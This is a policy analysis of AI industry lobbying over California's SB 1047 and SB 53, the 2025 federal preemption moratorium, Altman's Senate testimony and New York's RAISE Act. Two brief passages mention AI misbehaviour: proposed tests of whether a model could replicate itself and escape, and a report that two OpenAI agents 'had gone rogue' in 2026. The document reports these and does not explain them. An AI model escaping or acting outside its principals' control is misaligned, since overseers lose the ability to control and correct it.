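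Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California". Meta also had objections unrelated to rivals. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He thought developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Meta had a stake in this because people had downloaded its open Llama models more than 300 million times.

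Andreessen Horowitz (2024) combined nearly all these arguments in a letter of 2 August, before the amendments. The firm disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It wrote that Chinese companies were catching up, which made this "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens".

The firm also gave a legal reason why a developer might leave California. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and SB 1047 didn't say that a developer had to do business in California to be covered. The firm concluded that a developer could escape the bill by moving out of the state, though Wiener had said the opposite. If the firm was right, the legislature could have closed the gap by covering any model offered to Californians.

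The firm's evidence that companies would leave was weaker. It listed Apple, HP and Tesla among companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere, but those decisions came before SB 1047, and one article it cited attributed a move to Houston to saving costs and recruiting talent. Apple and Meta's decision to withhold some AI products from the European Union was a better example. Wiener's counterexample was California's 2018 privacy law. At an event held by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, he said opponents "told us that everyone was going to leave California", and added, "That did not happen". The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because a company with Californian customers has to follow the privacy law wherever it is based.

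Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the thresholds would soon cover start-ups. It pointed out that many had raised well over $100 million and that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold each year. But a company could raise that much without spending it all on training one model. The firm compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s that would now restrict smartphones. The $100 million floor guarded against becoming outdated in this way, because a model that cost less to train stayed exempt however many operations its training took. The firm had a stronger case on fine-tuning, because the version of the bill it was criticizing set no minimum cost for it. The final text set a minimum of $10 million.

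The claim about secrets also concerned the earlier version of the bill. The firm feared that a competitor could obtain confidential material through a public records request. As passed, the bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, though developers would still have had to show them to the attorney general.

Other opponents worried about open-weight models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never took effect, but by 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese anyway. SB 1047 might have made this happen sooner.

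### Supporters inside the industry

Elon Musk wrote on 26 August that California "should probably pass" the bill. He had been calling for AI regulation for years, which is enough to explain his support, though his company, xAI, was then behind OpenAI and might have gained from rules that slowed the leader.

In September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill, some of them contradicting their own employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, had already supported it in an interview for The Markup's article. He accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" and said that Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the approval that internal safety rules required. He doubted that a company would follow its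 own procedures once a lot of money and reputation were at stake.

Kokotajlo described the same competitive pressure as the bill's opponents but drew the opposite conclusion. So did Wiener, who told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. In June, Kokotajlo and more than a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for better protection for whistleblowers, and soon afterwards an Assembly committee recommended expanding the bill's whistleblower protections. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their lengthy letters opposing the bill.

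Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener published a letter in July answering what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The warning referred to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener denied that an honest mistake could lead to prison.

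### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) took a different approach from the other developers in a letter of 23 July, declining to support the bill as it stood but promising to do so if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to require a safety protocol without dictating its contents, and to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe. The table compares its main requests with the bill as passed.

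| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill as passed in August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | No division, but an existing agency took over some of its powers and a new nine-member board had to approve that agency's regulations | Partly met |
| Before any harm occurs, act only against missing protocols, false statements and imminent dangers | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation | Partly met |
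| Make the quality of the protocol count when a court judges whether a developer took reasonable care | Included | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Met |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Removed | Met |
| Remove the duty on cloud companies to check the identity of large customers | Kept | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | 72 hours | Not met |
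| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered | Not met |

Like Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the perjury clause and the division's discretion, so the table can't show whose letter persuaded Wiener on those points.

Anthropic also appealed to competitiveness, but to argue for a narrower bill. It wrote in July that its amendments would avoid impeding "US competitiveness". In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that its worries about innovation had been "greatly reduced" and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It expected the burden to be feasible for companies like itself. It also blamed much of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who it said had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens until very late.

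The concessions won over few other opponents. OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day that Anthropic sent its second one. In a 19 August letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, customer checks and shutdown mandates.

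### How far the veto followed the companies' arguments

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for what to regulate. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

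Newsom made little use of the companies' competitive claims in his veto message. He did not mention China or companies leaving the state. He did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", a warning similar to what Meta and OpenAI had written. His remark that safety methods were still evolving resembles Meta's complaint about missing standards and Anthropic's case for flexible rules.

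Newsom contradicted the bill's opponents on two points. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, but Newsom disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating them, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Andreessen Horowitz had feared that the bill would affect small companies, but Newsom criticized it for leaving out small models. A law that also covered small models could have burdened more start-ups than SB 1047 would have. He did not address the Chamber of Commerce's complaints about liability, customer checks or shutdowns.

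Newsom's veto message gives only the reasons he chose to publish, and he had worried about California's lead before most of the letters arrived. At an AI symposium in May, he said that overregulation could put the state "in a perilous position", but also that California had an obligation to lead. Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress from California also urged a veto, which probably made one easier for a Democratic governor. Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, and OpenAI quoted her. Because the politicians' arguments overlapped with the industry's, it is hard to separate the pressure each put on Newsom. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so general hostility to AI regulation does not explain the veto.

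SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts some doubt on his stated reason for the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is at least as open as SB 1047 to the criticism that it overlooks small, dangerous models. The two bills differ more in how much they demand of large developers, which suggests that this burden mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied. By the time he signed SB 53, he had also received the analysis he wanted. According to the California State Senate, he convened a group of experts after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two others, and it published its final report in June 2025. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

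### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the experts' recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and said it was much narrower than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as amended in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
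| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in the cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Safety document | A protocol that had to meet a duty of reasonable care | A published framework that the developer must follow, with no state standard for its contents |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
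| Bar on risky releases | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | None |
| Disclosure for each model | Statement to the attorney general within 30 days after release | Public report before or at release |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks |
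| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for repeats | $1 million |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the day they release it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. SB 1047 let developers send their statement to the attorney general up to a month after release. But under SB 53, no official has to approve the report before the model comes out, and a developer may release a model even if its report describes an alarming risk.

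The gap between the penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the cost of training a model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation of SB 1047 could have brought a penalty of $100 million, 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

The committee's analysis lists changes made to SB 53 during 2025 "to address opposition concerns". They included dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. Developers' risk assessments for models they use internally became confidential reports to the state's emergency office. The list is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the veto message, because the legislature's staff connected the changes to the objections. It does not show how many of those objections concerned competition rather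 than cost or legal exposure.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Anthropic (2025) said that it still preferred federal regulation, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill now included several features that Anthropic had requested without success in 2024, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and whistleblower rules that excluded contractors. But SB 53 lacks the rule that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal, which would have made a developer share liability if a weak safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

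Labor, civil society and AI safety groups also supported SB 53. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. Wiener's office defended the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". In the two-company game, a duty that binds both companies has the same effect, though SB 53 requires companies to disclose information and doesn't require them to submit their models to anyone. New York's legislature was pursuing a similar law, the RAISE Act.

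### Auditors and certification in 2026

California returned to outside checks with SB 813 and the auditor registry AB 1405, signed in September 2026 with backing from OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, proposing that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers who volunteered and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 the same year, proposing that AI auditors enroll with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct.

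As introduced, neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Certification under SB 813 was optional, and developers could seek it before or after a release. AB 1405 regulated auditors but did not require developers to hire one. SB 53 does not require this either, so a register of auditors adds no check on a frontier model unless its developer volunteers for an audit or another law requires one.

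## The 2025 campaign to override state AI laws

In 2025, several of the largest AI companies asked the federal government to override state AI laws. They argued that differing state rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the broadest proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order in December. Only two years before the campaign, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate to create a federal agency to license powerful models.

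### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing what rules they would make if given the power. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, records Altman's answer. He wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model could replicate itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed.

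Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. The plan would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. He said a law could set the threshold by computing power, but he preferred to set it by capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold. Altman also said that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it, about twice the 90-day window in the draft federal order of May 2026.

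Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with him at the same hearing, saying she did not think a new agency was needed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing regulators.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be to winning the race. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agreed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, added that preapproval requirements, "including at state levels", would slow innovation.

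| Issue | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | An agency should license models above a threshold | "Disastrous", in the form Cruz described |
| Safety standards | Models should have to pass set tests before deployment | Industry should work out standards first, and government could then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Voluntary testing with the US AI Safety Institute |
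| China | Some set of controls should have global effect | Regulation must not slow American companies |

The reasons Altman gave Cruz had little to do with reviewing finished models. He said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would lose influence if it restricted training data more than other countries did or failed to build enough infrastructure and chips. A 30-day test of a finished model would affect none of these. More relevantly, he said people would buy a foreign product if rules prevented American companies from making the best one. He described the American lead as "not a huge amount of time", but did not estimate how much of it a review would use up.

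Cruz also asked about something nobody at the hearing was proposing. He gave California's SB 1047 as an example of the danger and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it by large majorities before the governor vetoed it. The bill did not require state approval to release a model. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone even on his side of the committee wanted European-style preapproval.

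Schatz then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He came closest to explaining his change of position when he said that experience of how the world works had made him more afraid that policy could "go too far and have really bad consequences", but he did not say what he had learned. In later written answers, OpenAI praised its voluntary work with the AI Safety Institute as a good model for protecting national security. It said it still stood by the safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Asked whether it also stood by its commitments to the Biden administration, it replied only that it continued to prioritize safe development.

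Observers offered less flattering explanations. thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. Fortune (2025) pointed out that it was also a perfect opportunity to promote OpenAI for Countries, an overseas expansion of the company's data-centre project announced the day before. Altman was also now answering a Republican chairman who opposed even voluntary guidance documents, and he would have given much the same testimony whether he had sincerely changed his mind or was adapting to a new audience.

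### What the companies asked the White House for

Two months before that hearing, the companies had submitted written requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had invited comments for the AI Action Plan it was drafting. The office received more than 8,700 comments, according to TechTarget.

OpenAI's submission, signed by its policy chief (Lehane, 2025), proposed that companies voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned in return for relief from state laws. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and could test models on secure federal premises. Companies that took part would also get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as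 an example of such a rule, although Newsom had vetoed it almost six months earlier.

An exemption from state law could make submission the better choice in the two-company game. But this works only while states have laws that companies want to avoid and only participating companies are exempt. If Congress overrode state laws for every company, it would lose its main incentive for companies to accept testing.

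OpenAI's argument about China was more specific than Altman's testimony. The company claimed that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The claim is plausible for open-weight models, since a developer with no American office can publish one online and ignore a state's demand for documents. It is less convincing for a Chinese company that sells its services to American businesses, because a state can penalize those customers or the company's local partners. OpenAI also warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", though it rated DeepSeek's R1 as at best on par with several American models.

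To show the burden, OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. The count is a poor measure of what companies will have to do, since most bills never pass and many don't concern frontier models. In March 2025, no state had the kind of frontier safety law OpenAI wanted to escape, so Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the request as relief from state rules "if and when enacted". Altman similarly told the Senate in May that it was difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Senator Cynthia Lummis had just put the US lead over China at about six months, but neither of them said how much state laws would shorten that lead.

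Google wanted the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", as TechTarget reported. It also told the White House that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to how bad regulation hurts competitiveness. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, also asked for relief from state laws. It argued that the United States needed strong open models so that developers in other countries would not build on Chinese ones.

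Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had fought SB 1047, wanted only the federal government to make any rules on how companies develop models, while states would keep the power to punish harmful uses. The firm had long argued that government should regulate uses of AI rather than its development, a principle that would rule out most mandatory testing before release.

Anthropic's submission differed from the others mainly in not asking the White House to override state laws. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to build up its ability to test both American and foreign models for national security risks. The company was at least as worried about China as OpenAI was, and it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It proposed tighter export controls on chips and better protection of American laboratories against theft. Google, by contrast,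 complained that the existing export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

The submissions cited competition with China to support very different policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both feared China but still wanted federal officials to test their models. OpenAI saw state laws as the threat to the American lead.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans went further than OpenAI had asked when, in May 2025, they added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures. For ten years, no state or local government would be able to enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

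The moratorium was much broader than the argument for it. Companies had complained about state rules on frontier models, but the House text also covered state laws on automated hiring decisions, insurance algorithms and deceptive chatbots. Altman had told Lummis that he wanted "one Federal framework that is light touch", and OpenAI had offered access to its models in return for relief from state laws. The House text included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws and no framework for frontier models, and it required nothing of companies in return.

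The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting mainly on taxes and health spending, so the result was not clear evidence of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish their testing policies.

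Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the package with a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concerned federal money. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of certain broadband funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. This helped the provision qualify under the Senate's rules, but rural states could lose money for internet connections because of their AI laws.

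Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their powers and asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed it. They had little reason to be swayed by the argument about China, because most of the laws they were defending did not apply to frontier developers.

Child safety was an even harder problem for the moratorium's supporters. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had told Altman at the May hearing that Congress should not overregulate but could not repeat "the mistakes of the Internet and social media era". Altman had agreed that the internet age had not protected children particularly well. Many Republicans saw social media as proof that Congress would fail to act, and were reluctant to stop states from acting in its place.

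Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, cared most about copyright and control over a person's likeness. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years. It would also have exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said that companies could use this condition to challenge the exempted laws in court. Blackburn withdrew her support a day after agreeing to the compromise.

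Republicans also disagreed about the technology companies. Cruz thought state regulation repeated Europe's mistakes, while Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted the companies and objected to overriding the states for their benefit. Hawley had worried at the 2023 hearing that AI might serve "the power of the few". While the moratorium was pending, Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* observed that even the right was starting to get nervous about what might go wrong.

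Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, and even Cruz voted in favor. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since the compromise had collapsed and senators who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Still, fear of losing to China was not enough to hold a Republican majority together when the proposal also threatened laws that Republican voters liked. A narrower moratorium, covering only state rules on frontier model security as OpenAI had suggested, would have avoided many of these objections.

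### The executive order of December 2025

The companies and their allies kept lobbying after the vote. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the White House that differing state laws were among the most pressing barriers to AI adoption and disproportionately harmed small businesses. This argument is about compliance costs and would hold even if China had no AI industry. House leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

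On 11 December Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It states that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that excessive state regulation stands in the way of winning. It names Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. The order gives federal agencies several ways to pressure states.

| Method | What the order requires | Main limit |
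|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws | Judges decide, and they need a constitutional or statutory ground |
| A list of laws | The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Funding | Commerce withholds some leftover broadband money from states with listed laws, and other agencies consider conditions on their grants | Agencies can add only conditions that Congress has allowed |
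| Disclosure rules | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override state ones | The commission's powers cover communications, and may not extend to AI developers |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers | A policy statement does not bind the courts |

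A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency issues a rule under a power Congress has given it. OpenAI had acknowledged in March, in a footnote to Lehane's submission, that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Without a new statute, the Justice Department has to rely on existing law or the Constitution. It could argue that a state is burdening commerce between the states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs. It could also argue that a state is violating free speech by forcing companies to publish information, which could threaten the disclosure duties in California's SB 53.

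The funding threat can work without a court victory. A governor who expects to lose broadband money may veto a bill or ask legislators to weaken it, and nobody will know whether the order would have survived a legal challenge. The threat's effects are also hard to measure, because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

The order also told White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure and on how states buy and use AI themselves. Concerns about child safety had helped to defeat the moratorium, so that exemption suggests that the White House had learned from the Senate vote. The order did not require an exemption for frontier safety laws such as SB 53.

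The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. California still continued to legislate, and nine months after Trump's order Newsom signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so their objection to state law evidently depended on what the law required.

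### Preemption in Congress in late 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption law when Altman spoke to reporters in September 2026. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He thought it had failed because people found it hard "to regulate the right things and not slow down innovation". This explanation leaves out the companies' role. Altman had warned the Senate in 2025 about setting standards too early, and some of OpenAI's competitors had lobbied for a moratorium that would have removed state rules without creating federal ones.

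By then Altman's position had changed again. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that in July, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he told members of Congress that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Such a law could also preempt state laws, but it would be very different from the measure the House approved in 2025.

At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz had promised a bill that would create a "regulatory sandbox" and prevent needless state overregulation. The bill he introduced that September would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules but not override state laws. A bill that did override them would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, because the budget procedure that Republicans used in 2025 does not suit ordinary regulation. Supporters of preemption therefore need votes from Democrats, who have little reason to give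 up state laws without a federal standard in return.

A bill written to win those votes could combine national duties for frontier developers with limits on state law, which would be closer to Amodei's 2025 proposal than to the moratorium. Trump could veto such a bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any preemption bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

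## New York's RAISE Act and AI money in elections

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, while Congress was debating the moratorium on state AI laws. The bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, much as SB 1047 would have in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording from SB 53, California's milder law. By then a super PAC funded by AI investors was campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

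### The act as passed and as rewritten

A New York governor can ask for changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains. Hochul did so in the second week of December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), people who had seen her draft said it replaced the original with text almost identical to SB 53. Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, then negotiated some stricter terms back in. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

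The table compares the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the rewrite the Senate published to carry out the December agreement.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such models | Those that had trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in annual revenue |
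| Harm addressed | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Bar on risky releases | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | None |
| Safety plan | Published before release, with protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Published and followed, with no state standard for how safe is safe enough |
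| Report on each new model | None, though developers had to keep test records | Public report by the day of release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
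| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Neither version required official approval before a release, but under the June text the attorney general could have sued a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the developer's own policy allowed the release. Under the rewrite, the attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own safety plan. A company is therefore bound by a promise not to release models above a certain level of danger, but has more freedom if it promises less.

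The change to theft reporting received less attention. The June text could have required a report within 72 hours if a foreign rival copied a model's parameters, even if nobody was hurt. The rewrite does not count such a theft as a reportable incident in itself. That is an odd result for people worried about China, because stealing parameters would be one of the quickest ways for a Chinese developer to catch up.

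The new revenue threshold also favors some foreign developers, because it exempts companies with low revenue from the act's main duties. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out that a test based on computing costs would have covered companies with plenty of venture capital but little revenue, as well as Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenues.

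One clause looks a little like licensing because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

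Bores said the final deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The San Francisco Public Press called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. New York's shorter reporting deadline is a real difference, and its new office can add reporting duties without new legislation. Other gains are smaller. New York requires developers to describe how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" them, but Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks this distinction may have no practical effect. New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections.

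Legislators had already weakened the bill before Hochul did. An earlier print, also published by the New York State Senate, required an independent audit every year and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill in June.

### Who asked for the changes

Opponents of the RAISE Act repeated most of the competitive claims made against SB 1047. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, warned that the bill risked "driving AI talent and investment elsewhere". Eight trade associations and think tanks predicted in a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that the bill would undermine New York's lead in technology. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms backed by Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Protect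 New York's Tech Economy* that the bill would hand much of the market to "entrenched tech companies".

These claims do not match the bill's text well. The bill covered any frontier model deployed in New York, wherever its developer was based. A start-up would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on computing power. On a campaign page against the bill, the AI Alliance gave the threshold as $5 million for a frontier model or a model distilled from one, leaving out the $100 million minimum.

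Objections to the bill's legal standards match the outcome more closely. In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the phrases "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" vague and complained that developers would be liable for other people's misuse. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk", and the definition of harm that relied on foreseeable misuse. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), Hochul likewise said that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

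The request to copy California came from Tech:NYC, an association that represents Google and Meta. In June it had strongly urged a veto, according to the National Law Review. By December one of its representatives had told the New York Times that it wanted the act to look more like California's law. The American Prospect reported this and that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who also opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The bill's supporters had held one too. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) praised the act's alignment with California's law for "reducing patchwork policy".

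Large companies also lobbied heavily. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Bores said in June that Andreessen Horowitz was calling legislators. Public advertising cost much less. Feedbagel's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened After Tech Companies and Universities Lobby* put one campaign by technology companies and universities at $17,000 to $25,000.

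In a letter on 12 December, parents, including some who blamed chatbots and social media for their children's deaths, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, helped organize the letter. The sponsors deserve most of the credit for the 72-hour deadline, since Hochul's draft had allowed 15 days. Gounardes also cited the new office as a gain. It is less clear who wanted the later start date.

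The evidence of industry influence is strong, but most of it concerns objections to vague standards and conflicting state rules, rather than warnings that the US would lose its lead in AI. President Trump's December order against state AI laws may have added to the pressure, though Hochul sent her draft two days before he signed it.

### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

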